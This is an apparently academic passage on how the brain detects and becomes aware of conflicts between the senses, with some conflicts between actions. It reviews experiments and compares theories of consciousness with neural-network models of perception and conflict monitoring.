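3. So the brain does not need conscious states to combine the senses, but it does need them to let conflicting urges shape one action.

Morsella explains the difference by dividing the brain into several large systems. One uses all the senses to work out what is happening and how to handle objects. Others serve bodily needs, such as avoiding injury, breathing and eating. Each system can combine information on its own without consciousness, but the systems can influence one another only through conscious experience. They need to do so because they share the skeletal muscles, which move the body and can usually carry out only one plan at a time. This would explain why people are aware of chewing but not of the later stages of digestion, which depend on other kinds of muscle.

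People are also aware of different things in the two kinds of conflict. In the McGurk effect, a listener hears the result, such as "da", without noticing the conflict that produced it. The person with the hot dish feels the conflict but isn't aware of how the brain settles it, and learns the outcome only by holding on or letting go.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the examples. People might feel conflicting urges while an unconscious process alone chooses between them. Morsella objects that feelings suit actions too well to be mere by-products, since injury hurts and drinking when thirsty is pleasant. That makes a role for feelings plausible, but it does not show that they are what allows the urges to interact.

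The theory makes risky predictions, since a single clear exception would refute it. A person can pull a hand off a hot stove before becoming aware of the heat, but should never be able to keep it there without being conscious of the pain. Flashing the word "endure" too briefly for people to see should also not help them tolerate cold water for longer.

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) write in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that the support so far comes mainly from sorting everyday examples into conscious and unconscious conflicts. They also describe laboratory studies in which people reported stronger feelings when they held two incompatible intentions to move than when they held compatible ones. Conflicts that involved only smooth muscle, the kind that controls the pupils, did not have this effect.

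### Sounds and unseen flashes

In ordinary ventriloquism, people are aware of both signals, so a stricter test of whether the brain combines the senses without awareness is to hide one of them. In *Invisible Flashes Alter Perceived Sound Location*, Delong, Aller and colleagues (2018) played a burst of noise from the left, centre or right while a small disc flashed 3 degrees to the left or right. One eye received the flash while the other received constantly changing patterns, which usually kept the flash from reaching awareness. The researchers set the brightness of the flash so that each person would see it on about 40 per cent of trials.

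People reported where the noise came from, how clearly they had seen the flash, and whether the flash had been in the upper or lower half of the display. The researchers scored the reported sound positions as −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right. They subtracted the average score for left flashes from the average for right flashes, so a positive difference means the reported positions shifted towards the flash.

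| Shift in reported sound position | Flash seen | Flash not seen |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (33 people) | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Second experiment (18 people) | 0.51 | 0.09 |

Each step on the scale corresponds to 3 degrees, so moving an unseen flash by 6 degrees shifted the reported location of the sound by about a quarter of a degree, compared with about one and a half degrees for a seen flash. The effect of unseen flashes was small but statistically reliable in both experiments. In the second, the flash's brightness stayed constant, so brightness cannot explain why seen flashes had more influence.

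People who say they saw nothing may still have a faint impression. To rule this out, Delong and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people who did no better than chance at saying whether an unseen flash was high or low. The shift hardly changed. But the high and low positions were only 2.4 degrees apart, while the left and right positions were 6 degrees apart, so someone might have vaguely sensed that the flash was on the left without knowing its height. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may have scored at chance through bad luck.

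The larger effect of seen flashes does not prove that awareness makes the senses combine more strongly. A weak response in the visual cortex could make a flash both harder to see and less able to attract a sound. Alternatively, seen flashes may reach additional brain areas that combine the senses more strongly.

Awareness may matter more for some kinds of information than for others. In *Semantic and spatial congruency mould audiovisual integration depending on perceptual awareness*, Delong and Noppeney (2021) found that pictures shifted the apparent position of sounds even when people did not see the pictures. A match in meaning between picture and sound strengthened the shift only when people saw the picture. In earlier experiments that Delong and colleagues cite, the McGurk effect disappeared when people were not aware of the moving face. The brain may therefore need a conscious signal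 for the McGurk effect but not for ventriloquism, although Morsella treats the two alike. His argument requires only that people do not have to notice the *conflict*, and this holds for both effects.

### Doubts about combining the senses outside awareness

Deroy, Faivre and colleagues (2016), in *The Complex Interplay Between Multisensory Integration and Perceptual Awareness*, point out that people in most such experiments are conscious of one of the two signals. A sound they hear may affect activity throughout the brain, including in areas that respond to a picture they are not aware of. The result would then show a conscious signal interacting with an unconscious one, not two unconscious signals combining.

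They discuss two attempts to get round this problem. In one, sleeping people learned to associate tones with pleasant or unpleasant smells, and later sniffed differently when they heard the tones alone. But the sleepers may have been briefly conscious of the tones and smells and forgotten them by morning. In the other, published in 2014, researchers presented people who were awake with a written digit and a spoken digit, neither of which they could consciously perceive. The people still showed signs of having compared the two, but only if they had first practised with digits they could perceive. Even then, the brain may have worked out the meaning of each digit separately and compared the meanings, without combining anything specifically visual or auditory.

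Deroy and colleagues conclude that comparing two signals does not necessarily mean integrating them. Comparison matters more for the hand-off, because a conflict signal depends on the brain registering that two pieces of information differ, not on merging them. If the digit result is sound, it suggests that the brain can sometimes register a difference when the person is aware of neither piece, at least after conscious practice.

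Another doubt is that people who report seeing and feeling an object at once may be switching attention rapidly between the two. In one experiment in the review, people saw and felt patterns whose direction of movement was ambiguous. They could not perceive and report the direction in both senses at the same time, and their awareness seemed to alternate between vision and touch. Someone who looks at a bar while holding it might likewise be aware of its seen height at one moment and its felt height the next, and would have to remember one to notice that the other was different.

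### Rivalry between the eyes

In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image, and people usually see one image for a few seconds, then the other. Morsella counts this as an unconscious conflict because people see only one image at a time and are unaware that the two are competing. However, they do see the switch between images, and this awareness may play some part.

Zou, He and Zhang (2016) removed that possibility by making the conflicting patterns invisible. Neuroscience News' *Human Early Visual Cortex Subconsciously Resolves Invisible Conflicts* describes how they showed each eye red and green stripes at right angles to those in the other eye. The colours alternated at 30 cycles a second, so fast that both patterns looked like the same plain yellow disc. The stripes still produced activity in the early visual cortex, but very little in the parietal and frontal areas.

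The invisible stripes also competed. When one eye's plain disc changed to invisible stripes, people noticed no change, but about 200 milliseconds later the brain began to suppress the signal from the other eye. Brief test images shown to one eye at a time suggested that two sets of invisible stripes kept competing. Competition within vision can therefore start and bias processing without the person being aware of any difference.

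This is stronger evidence for unconscious conflict than ventriloquism provides, but it comes from a specialised mechanism for comparing the two eyes, and the brain may handle touch differently. The same research group had earlier found that rivalry requires focused attention. This fits the finding by Nuiten and colleagues that a conflict signal disappeared when people's attention was elsewhere. Detecting a conflict may therefore depend on attention even when it does not depend on awareness.

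Touch can influence rivalry too. Deroy and colleagues describe experiments by Lunghi and her co-workers in which people explored a ridged surface with a finger while each eye saw stripes in a different direction. Stripes that matched the ridges stayed visible for longer if people were already seeing them, and appeared sooner if they were hidden. These effects depended on the ridges and stripes having the same spacing, direction and location. Touch also made it easier to detect faint changes in the hidden image, so it seems to have strengthened the visual signal that matched the ridges.

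These experiments are some of the best evidence about touch and unconscious vision, because the brain evidently compared what the hand felt with an image the person could not see. However, people were fully conscious of both the ridges and the conflicting stripes, so the experiments do not show that the conflict itself was unconscious.

### When the discrepancy is too large to miss

People typically miss the conflicts between the senses that Morsella uses as examples, but they notice many others. Deroy and colleagues note that people locating a light and a sound often report two different places. In the odd-one-out task with seen and felt bars, people frequently noticed that the two heights disagreed. Ventriloquism therefore doesn't show that people are never aware of conflicts between the senses.

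Morsella can reply that noticing an outcome doesn't mean awareness was needed to reach it. People might become aware of two heights only after unconscious causal inference has separated them, just as they become aware of "da" only after the brain has combined a voice with a face. Morsella also allows that people can sometimes be conscious of the separate signals, and Soto-Faraco and Alsius found evidence of this for the timing of speech.

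The reply is reasonable, but it makes the original claim hard to test, since any noticed conflict could be the outcome of an unconscious process. Researchers could test the claim by varying the distance between a sound and an unseen flash. Marly and colleagues found that a visible light shifts the perceived location of a sound by a smaller share of the distance between them when they are farther apart. If the influence of unseen flashes weakened with distance in the same way, the brain would be separating distant signals without awareness. If it did not, separating them might require awareness, or at least the stronger brain activity that goes with it.

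Separating the signals does not resolve the conflict, because the person still has to work out which sense is right. The brain's ability to locate a puppet's voice automatically is not evidence that it can also work this out automatically.

### Are conflicts over action always felt?

Morsella's theory does not require people to be conscious of every adjustment they make, although unnoticed movement corrections seem to contradict the other half of his argument. People who drew with a hidden hand used skeletal muscles to counteract a false picture of their movement, often without knowing it. They had a single goal, such as keeping a line straight, and no bodily need opposed it. Their task would have resembled carrying a hot dish only if the correction had hurt.

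The theory isn't refuted, but the claim that "conflicts over what the body should do are felt" is too broad. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige make a similar point about choosing between actions. Circuits in the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures, can release one action and hold back competing ones without the person being aware of the competition.

It is also unclear which conflicts the theory covers. *Adaptive Skeletal Muscle Action Requires Anticipation and “Conscious Broadcasting”*, a later account of it, counts the conflicts in Stroop and flanker tasks as conscious. In those tasks, neither of the competing responses avoids pain or satisfies hunger. If competing key presses need consciousness, the theory's supporters have to explain why competing directions for the hand do not. Otherwise, they could classify a conflict only after finding out whether people felt it.

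*Dissociating Perception From Action During Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Adaptation* (Atas, Desender and colleagues, 2016) separated conflict in what people perceive from conflict in what they do. People pressed a left key for target arrows pointing up-left or down-left, and a right key for those pointing up-right or down-right. A smaller arrow appeared just before each target. If the small arrow pointed up-left and the target down-left, the two looked different but required the same key. If the small arrow pointed up-right instead, the two looked different and required different keys.

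People usually cope better with a conflict if they have just dealt with another. In this experiment, response times showed this benefit only when both conflicts were of the same kind, either in the arrows' appearance or between keys. The brain can therefore adjust to a perceptual conflict even when only one action is appropriate.

The researchers also showed some small arrows for 128 milliseconds, long enough to see, and others for only 14. After conflicts with these barely visible arrows, people made somewhat fewer errors on the next trial, but their response times showed no reliable benefit. Atas and colleagues conclude that an unseen conflict only sometimes leads to an adjustment. This does not settle whether the conflict itself was conscious, because a person who doesn't see the small arrow might still feel a moment's hesitation.

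### Two heights and two possible actions

Morsella distinguishes conscious conflicts from ordinary doubts, such as whether to go on holiday to Granada or Hawaii. People can put a doubt aside once they have decided, but someone holding a hot dish cannot switch off the pain. A noticed conflict between vision and touch does not fit neatly into either category. Realising that a cup looks like china but feels like plastic is usually closer to a doubt, since there may be no urge to do anything about it.

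Suppose someone picks up a dish that looks cool but burns their hand. They may feel torn between dropping it to avoid the pain and holding on to save the dinner, without ever thinking about how the dish looked. The conflict they feel is between two actions, not between touch and vision, so Morsella's theory gives little reason to expect people to notice that their senses disagree.

One could extend the theory by proposing that people notice a discrepancy when the two senses call for different actions. A glass that looks narrower than it feels calls for two different grips, so becoming aware of the conflict might be useful. Competition between actions may be one reason people were slower to locate a sound when Marly and colleagues placed a light somewhere else.

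But the bar experiment by Ernst and Banks counts against the proposal. A bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall will look taller than an ordinary 55 mm bar but feel shorter, so the two senses support different answers. Participants made comparisons of this sort, yet none reported noticing a conflict. Perhaps people notice a conflict when doing so is useful for the task, as it was in the odd-one-out task, rather than when the conflict leaves two answers open. People can also be surprised by the feel of a product even when they have no decision to make about it.

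A simple experiment could test the proposal directly. When the picture is clear, the brain's combined estimate for a bar that looks 58 mm and feels 52 mm is about 56.9 mm. Experimenters could ask people to compare this bar with an ordinary one of either 55 mm or 58.8 mm. Both differ from the combined estimate by 1.9 mm, so the two comparisons should be about equally hard. But vision and touch point to opposite answers with the 55 mm bar and to the same answer with the 58.8 mm bar. If competing actions make people notice discrepancies, they should report more conflicts with the 55 mm bar, even though the discrepancy is the same in both comparisons.

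### Three other accounts of noticing

Other theories of consciousness offer different explanations of how a conflict might come to a person's notice. Their supporters did not design them for disagreements between touch and vision, so applying them to the hand-off takes some extrapolation. Imagine that a person sees and feels the same mismatched bar many times and notices the mismatch on half of the trials. The theories suggest different things about what should change on those trials:

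| Theory | What should change when the person notices |
|---|---|
| Supramodular interaction theory | Nothing in particular, unless the mismatch sets conflicting urges against each other |
| Global workspace theory | Information about the mismatch suddenly becomes available across much of the brain |
| Predictive processing | More error remains after the brain has adjusted its predictions |
| Higher-order theories | The brain represents its own seeing and feeling differently, even if the sensory signals are the same |

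Global workspace theory holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), written partly by leading supporters of the theory, describes a late burst of amplification, called ignition, that spreads across connected areas of the higher sensory, parietal and especially prefrontal cortex. A weak conflict signal might guide the hand without causing ignition, while a stronger one could cause it and become available for speech, memory and reasoning. This would also explain how noticing a conflict makes deliberate evaluation possible.

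If ignition is all-or-nothing, noticing a conflict should be too. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige think the best evidence for this is that people searching for two targets in quick succession tend either to see the second clearly or to miss it. The joystick experiment by Pereira and colleagues fits less well, because participants who said there was no deviation were still less confident when the deviation was large. Workspace theorists could answer that an unconscious signal lowered the participants' confidence.

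If the brain broadcast both the seen height and the felt height, the person would be aware of both, but not necessarily of the difference between them, just as someone can know two telephone numbers without noticing that they end in the same digit. The theory can explain how someone notices the conflict only if the brain also broadcasts the result of comparing the two heights.

According to *predictive processing*, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. Lower levels of processing resolve the errors they can and pass the rest to higher levels. A person might notice a conflict when an error persists at those higher levels. This would explain why people who have adapted their grip to a misleading block are worse at detecting the mismatch, since adapting removes some of the error. It would also explain why noise makes conflicts harder to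 notice, since the brain gives less weight to errors in unreliable signals.

But an error could reach a high level of processing and still be unconscious. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige note that predictive processing explains the structure of experience but not why experience exists. The size of an error also can't determine by itself what a person notices, since when Solyga and colleagues froze the view of people who were walking, some thought the world had lurched forward.

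*Higher-order theories* hold that a perception is conscious when the brain also represents that it is having that perception. On this view, two people could receive equally strong signals from the eye and the hand and correct their movements equally well, but only one might notice a conflict. The patients with frontal lobe damage who corrected a tilted line without becoming aware of it fit this description, but they also fit workspace theory, which also gives the prefrontal cortex an important role.

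Conflicts that people notice may support higher-order theories less than they seem to. On any theory of consciousness, people have to represent something about their own seeing and feeling to report that a bar looks taller than it feels. That doesn't show that they need such a representation just to see the bar.

### A word and a guess

One experiment seems to favour workspace theory by showing that awareness changes how two sources of information interact. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of a barely visible word and of what people believed it to be in *Interaction between top-down decision-driven congruency effect...*. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes the method and results in *Conscious awareness changes how the brain processes conflicting information*.

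In the first experiment, 31 people were shown the Chinese character for "yellow" or "blue" in one eye, while flickering patterns in the other eye often hid it. They pressed a key as fast as they could to report the colour of a target, then tried to identify the character. The target's colour could conflict with the actual character or with what the person took it to be. For example, if the character meant "blue" but the person took it for "yellow", a yellow target conflicted only with the actual character.

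When people could not see the word, the effects of the word and of their interpretation added up. If a conflicting word slowed them by 25 milliseconds and a conflicting interpretation by 35, both together would slow them by 60. When people could see the word, the combined delay was smaller than the sum, so the two effects interacted. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment with 67 people, in which English colour words appeared for six milliseconds. The words did not change from trial to trial, so the difference between seen and unseen words did not depend on the strength of the stimulus.

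We would expect this if awareness brings sensory information and interpretation into a shared workspace, but there are other explanations. When the word was fully hidden, it had no significant effect on response times, so there was little effect for the interpretation to interact with. When people saw the word clearly, they presumably seldom misidentified it, so the crucial trials on which word and interpretation differed would have been rare. People also gave their interpretation after responding to the target, so the target's colour could have influenced it.

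In *B or 13?*, 60 people saw a shape that could be either the letter B or the number 13, together with letters or numbers that they sometimes could not see. The surrounding characters affected how people read the shape even when unseen, though less than when seen. As with sounds and flashes, the influence was stronger with awareness but did not depend on it entirely. Neither experiment involved touch or required anyone to decide which of two senses was right.

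### The 2025 test of two theories

Ferrante and colleagues compared global workspace theory with integrated information theory in a large study. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a unified whole, and places this mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

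The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Depending on the group, the researchers used brain scans, magnetic recordings or electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw, with a burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. Integrated information theory predicted activity and synchronisation at the back of the cortex for as long as the picture was visible.

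Both theories had some success. A computer program could tell from the electrodes at the back of the brain whether people saw a face or an object, with more than 95 per cent accuracy, for about as long as the picture was shown. From the prefrontal electrodes, it was right about 70 per cent of the time, but only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. However, the prefrontal cortex carried little information about which way a face was turned, and it generally showed no second burst of activity when pictures disappeared. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that poor sensitivity can't explain the missing burst, because the same sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared. The researchers also did not find the lasting synchronisation that integrated information theory predicted.

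These results challenge both theories without refuting either. Supporters of each theory could change their view of which brain areas are involved and still keep its central principles. Supporters of workspace theory have also published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to continue the comparison in monkeys and mice.

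The study provides only indirect evidence about what turns an unnoticed signal into a noticed one. Every picture was easy to see, so the study tested where and for how long the brain represents things that people are already conscious of. Results from patients with frontal lobe damage also suggest that the prefrontal cortex might matter more for noticing a conflict than for seeing a face.

To compare the theories on the hand-off, researchers would have to record brain activity while people handle objects with the same discrepancy, which they notice on some trials and miss on others. They would also need trials in which people aren't asked for a report. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige cite evidence that some frontal activity reflects reporting a percept rather than having it, so a burst of activity that occurs only when people expect a question might come from preparing the answer rather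 than from noticing the conflict.

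## Whether neural-network theories of perception leave out the hand-off

Theories of consciousness ask what makes a person aware of a signal in the brain. Neural-network theories of perception start at the other end and ask how networks of simple connected units could turn light on the retina or pressure on the skin into a percept. A critic could argue that they stop too early:

1. Neural-network theories explain perception as a learned mapping from sensory input to a percept.
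2. When touch and vision clash badly enough, people begin to evaluate their senses as well as perceive with them.
3. No mapping from sensory input to a percept explains how people get from perceiving to evaluating.
4. So neural-network theories of perception are incomplete.

The argument holds even if networks get percepts right. A network that reproduced every judgement in Rock and Victor's experiment, including the slight shift towards touch, would explain why a square seemed to be a rectangle, but not why about one in five people noticed something wrong, or why someone who notices might look away from the lens to check. It would combine its two inputs into one shape in the same way whether they agreed or not.

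The second premise is safe because it requires only that people begin to evaluate, not that they stop perceiving. Many people who notice a mismatch never check anything, but some clearly start checking, like the participants in Heller's stained-glass experiment who asked which sense to go by. The first and third premises are more doubtful.

### What counts as a neural-network theory

In an artificial neural network, each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strength of its connections, and passes on a signal. Training adjusts the connection strengths to reduce errors in the network's output. In a *feedforward* network, signals travel only from input towards output. In a *recurrent* network, they can also travel backwards or sideways, so activity can keep changing after the input arrives.

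*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) sets out the aims of researchers who use artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Their central claim is that building these networks is the best way to understand how the brain computes and learns. They choose a network's architecture, its training input and goal, and the rule for adjusting its connections, then compare the trained network with human behaviour and brain activity.

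The first premise fits some of these models very well. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, only turns pictures into labels. But Doerig and colleagues also include recurrent networks, and networks that model memory, decision-making and the control of movement. They want to explain the whole path from sensory input to complex, goal-directed behaviour, so they can't reply that evaluating the senses lies outside their subject.

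The argument depends largely on what "mapping" means. If a mapping is a fixed route from input to percept, the first premise is false of many network theories. If it is any process that turns an input and the system's current state into an output and a new state, every recurrent network computes one, but so does a brain that stops to think. The critic would then need to show that no network could go from perceiving to evaluating, and current networks' failures would not show that.

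Doerig and colleagues treat such failures as clues to how to build better models. They draw a comparison with astronomers who found planets straying from the orbits Newton's laws predicted. The astronomers kept the laws and looked for something they had left out, such as an unseen planet. This is a reasonable way to treat a young field, but it protects the approach from criticism a little too well, since supporters can always say that some future network will have the missing ability. A network that already has part of that ability would answer the critic better.

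### Good predictions and poor explanations

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022), a well-known critique, instead argues that deep networks, which have many layers of units, explain almost no findings from psychology. Supporters call these networks the best models of human vision largely because they classify photographs accurately and predict people's errors and brain responses better than other models do. But accurate predictions don't show that the networks work like human vision, since a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock that works in an entirely different way.

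Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test networks with controlled experiments, which change one thing at a time to find out what causes an effect. They criticise Brain-Score, a popular benchmark, for averaging over such changes. In one of the experiments it uses, researchers showed people photographs and line drawings of the same objects to find out how much people rely on shape. Brain-Score combines the results for both kinds of picture, so the score shows nothing about reliance on shape.

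The same problem would arise with touch and vision. Suppose researchers collected thousands of size judgements about everyday objects, which nearly always look and feel the same size. A network that always averaged the seen and felt sizes would predict these judgements about as well as one that first checked whether both came from the same object. Only experiments that vary the difference between seen and felt size can tell the two networks apart. Körding and colleagues could distinguish such models because they varied the distance between flashes and sounds.

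Replying to this critique in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann and colleagues (2023) accept that current networks fail many psychological tests, but point out that networks often overcome such limits. Earlier networks classified objects mainly by texture, for example, but some newer ones rely on shape about as much as people do. The critique is also aimed only at current deep networks. Bowers and colleagues themselves note that researchers judged the simpler networks of the 1980s by how many experimental findings they could explain. Some of the networks most relevant to conflict come from that older tradition.

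### A network that separates one event from two

Someone sitting in a stationary train may feel that it is moving when the train alongside pulls out. Their eyes suggest movement, but the balance organs in the inner ear do not. Rideaux, Storrs and colleagues built a feedforward network that can register this kind of conflict (*How multisensory neurons solve causal inference*, 2021).

One part of the network received short sequences of moving photographs, and another received noisy signals like those from the balance organs. Both fed a shared layer of 64 units. Separate outputs used this layer's activity to estimate how fast the observer was moving, how fast the scene was moving, and whether the two signals came from one event or two. The researchers trained the network on 48,000 pairs of signals and tested it on another 16,000. Its estimate of whether there was one event or two was correct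 about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The shared layer developed two kinds of unit that the researchers had not built in. *Congruent* units responded most when both senses indicated movement in the same direction, and *opposite* units responded most when the directions were opposite. Macaque monkeys have neurons of both kinds in an area that combines vision and balance, but the purpose of the opposite ones had been unclear. In the network, activity in congruent units pushed the answer towards one event, and activity in opposite units pushed it towards two.

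This signal is a conflict signal because it varies with the discrepancy between the senses and affects what the network does next. It developed in an ordinary feedforward network, so even a mapping in the narrow sense can register that two senses disagree.

When people decide that two motion signals have one source, their estimate of their own movement shifts further towards the misleading signal. The network also reproduced this effect, even though its decision can't change its estimate: the two are separate outputs, and neither feeds back to the other. The effect arose because the same sensory noise affected both, as in the causal inference model, so it doesn't require a hand-off.

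However, the researchers told the network during training which pairs came from one event, defining these as pairs whose speeds differed by less than the median difference. The network therefore learned to recognise large differences, but did not learn on its own that a single event usually produces matching signals. "Two events" is also just another output, and it doesn't trigger a second check of the signals or of which one might be wrong.

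### Keeping the difference as well as the average

*Complementary congruent and opposite neurons achieve concurrent multisensory integration and segregation* describes a model in which congruent neurons combine two sensory signals and, at the same time, opposite neurons compute the difference between them. The brain can then use the difference to judge whether combining the signals was a mistake, and to recover what each sense indicated.

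The simulated bars show why this would work. If $\hat S$ is the weighted average of the seen height $S_V$ and the felt height $S_H$, and $d = S_V - S_H$ is the difference, then

$$S_V = \hat S + w_H\,d, \qquad S_H = \hat S - w_V\,d$$

If a bar looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, and the brain gives vision a weight of 0.82 and touch a weight of 0.18, the weighted average is 56.9 mm and the difference is 6 mm. A brain that kept only the average, the difference and the weights could still recover both original heights. This would be one way for people to perceive a fused height and still find the odd bar out.

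*Atypical development of causal inference in autism inferred through a neurocomputational model* describes another network, in which a multisensory area computes whether a light and a sound share a source. Each unit represents a position in space. It excites its neighbours and inhibits units further away, so signals from nearby positions reinforce each other and those from distant positions compete.

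A neural network that receives input from two senses won't necessarily detect conflicts between them. Suppose researchers trained one to output a single height, using only bars that looked as tall as they felt. Given a bar that looked 70 mm tall and felt 40 mm tall, it would still output a height, perhaps the weighted average of 64.6 mm. Its training would not have rewarded it for detecting the difference.

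The network's inner layers might still contain information about the discrepancy between touch and vision. To find out, researchers could train a second program to read the discrepancy from the network's activity, much as Nuiten and colleagues did with brain recordings. But even if the program could read it, that information may have no effect on the network's answers. The researchers would also have to silence the units that carry it and see whether the answers changed.

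### Measuring competition between units

Conflict monitoring theory addressed a gap much like the one in the critic's argument. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) observed that most theories described what mental control does but not how the brain detects that it needs more control. Without that explanation, control would be like a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in.

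They proposed that the brain measures conflict, which they defined as the simultaneous activity of units that inhibit each other. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, give the formula:

$$E = -\sum_i \sum_j a_i\,a_j\,w_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activities of two units and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between them, which is negative if they inhibit each other. The minus sign in front makes conflict positive. In a later version of the model, Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, the two response units inhibit each other with a strength of −2. The formula counts the pair twice, once in each direction, so the conflict is $4a_1a_2$:

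| Activity of first unit | Activity of second unit | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.24 |

There is no conflict when only one unit is active, however strongly. For a given total activity, conflict is greatest when the units are equally active.

Botvinick and colleagues added a unit that computes this quantity to three existing networks, which were otherwise unchanged. In a network that performed the Stroop task, conflict was higher when the word and the ink colour disagreed, and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex is also higher in that case. In a network that completed words from their first two letters, conflict stayed high because "FI" activated "fish", "find", "fine" and "fire" together. This confirms that competition can occur without a mismatch, since nothing about those letters was inconsistent.

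The formula doesn't specify which units should count as competitors. For touch and vision, one unit might represent "one bar" and the other "two bars", with activities equal to the probabilities in the worked example of causal inference. Conflict would then be 0.29 when the seen and felt heights matched, 1.00 when they differed by 8.3 mm and 0.02 when they differed by 15 mm. If people noticed conflicts whenever this number was high, they would miss the largest discrepancies, which seems wrong.

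The units might instead stand for particular heights. A bar that clearly looked 70 mm tall and clearly felt 40 mm tall could then strongly activate two incompatible units, and conflict would be high. This better fits the idea of a bad clash between the senses, but it works only if the seen and felt heights compete within one set of units. If each sense has its own set and the two sets don't inhibit each other, the formula gives zero conflict.

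### From conflict to control

In the Stroop model, conflict also changes what the network does next. The amount of control on the next trial, $C(t+1)$, depends on the current control $C(t)$ and the current conflict $E(t)$:

$$C(t+1) = \lambda\,C(t) + (1-\lambda)\,[\alpha\,E(t)+\beta]$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put conflict on the same scale as control. $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1, determines how slowly control changes. If it is 0.5, control moves halfway towards the level that matches the latest conflict. If it is 0.95, control moves only 5 per cent of the way, so it reflects conflict over many trials. More control strengthens the signal to attend to the colour, which reduces the influence of the word.

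This contradicts a broad version of the third premise, because the network changes how it works in response to a conflict. Botvinick and colleagues describe an earlier network framework, by Schneider and Detweiler in 1987, in which conflicting messages to a processing module activated a central controller. Soar, a rule-based program from the same year and not a neural network, started a round of problem-solving when incompatible rules led to an impasse.

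But the Stroop model's instructions already specify that the colour is right and the word is irrelevant, so more control can only help. Someone who feels a square but sees it as a rectangle has no instruction about which sense to trust. If the conflict made them attend more closely to vision, they would become surer of the wrong shape.

A single number for conflict also doesn't specify what the conflict is about. Blais and colleagues showed that this matters even in the Stroop task. People show less interference from particular words that usually appear in the wrong colour, even if half of all the words in the list match their colour. The model reproduced this effect when conflict adjusted attention only to the colour that had just appeared, but not when it adjusted attention to all colours equally. To be useful to the café customer, a conflict signal would likewise have to be tied to the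 cup's material, not to its size or position.

### Mismatch, reset and search

Adaptive resonance theory, which the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg introduced in 1976, comes closer to describing what happens when a first interpretation fails. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* describes how an input activates a pattern of features, which then activates the category that fits best. The category sends back an expectation of which features should be present. Features that match the expectation stay active, and the network suppresses the rest.

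If too few features match, a burst of arousal switches off the chosen category. The original features become active again and select another category, and the search continues until one fits well enough. A setting called *vigilance*, written $\rho$, determines how much mismatch the network tolerates. When features are simply present or absent, the network rejects a category if

$$\frac{\text{number of input features that match the expectation}}{\text{number of features in the input}} < \rho$$

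Suppose seven of the cup's ten features match what the customer expects of china, but its weight, warmth and surface friction do not. The match is 0.7, so a network with a vigilance of 0.5 accepts "china". With a vigilance of 0.8, it rejects "china" and might settle on "plastic". Higher vigilance might therefore explain why people who mistrusted Rock and Victor's apparatus were more likely to notice the conflict, although nobody has fitted the theory to that experiment.

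Grossberg calls the search "hypothesis testing", but it involves less thought than the phrase suggests. *Deep ARTMAP* (2025), which develops the same kind of network for sorting data, describes the search as a simple routine that ranks the candidate categories and checks them one at a time. The routine doesn't check whether a lens is distorting the view or whether another test would help. The burst of arousal is also non-specific. It signals that the category fits badly, but not which features failed to match or which sense they came from.

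In this theory, when a category fits the features, the two strengthen and prolong each other's activity, a state called *resonance*. Grossberg (2013) writes in *Adaptive resonance theory* that "all conscious states are resonant states". Conscious recognition therefore comes only when the search has ended. The customer would become aware of a plastic cup, but not necessarily of the mismatch that ruled out china.

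The claim could also explain why people correct a hidden hand without noticing. To guide a movement, the brain subtracts where the arm is from where it should be, and the result falls to zero as the arm reaches its target. Grossberg argues that this kind of matching can't produce resonance, so it can't be conscious. But people notice large deviations, and the theory would have to explain this through another process that recognises the mismatch, perhaps one that has learned "my hand isn't going where it seems to be going" as a separate category.

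In *The Grossberg Code*, Dresp-Langley (2023) applies the theory to perception and robotics and states that prefrontal control is necessary when the senses give conflicting information. If so, reset and search alone would not resolve a serious conflict between touch and vision.

### A simulated workspace for difficult tasks

In *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) built a network that switches between automatic and effortful processing. They wanted to explain why people have to concentrate to work out 37 − 9 but see and move without effort, even though seeing and moving require enormous amounts of computation.

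The network consists of specialised processors and workspace units. The processors handle words, colours and names, and each word or colour connects directly to the matching name. The connections from words are stronger than those from colours, because people read words more often than they name colours. The workspace units connect widely to one another and to the processors, and they can strengthen a processor's input up to twofold or shut it off.

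At first, the network only named colours, which it could do without the workspace. It then read colour words printed in the wrong ink. The word and the colour conflicted on every trial, but the stronger word pathway won quickly and the network still didn't need the workspace. Finally, the researchers switched the task without warning from reading the word to naming the ink. The network kept reading the word and made a series of errors.

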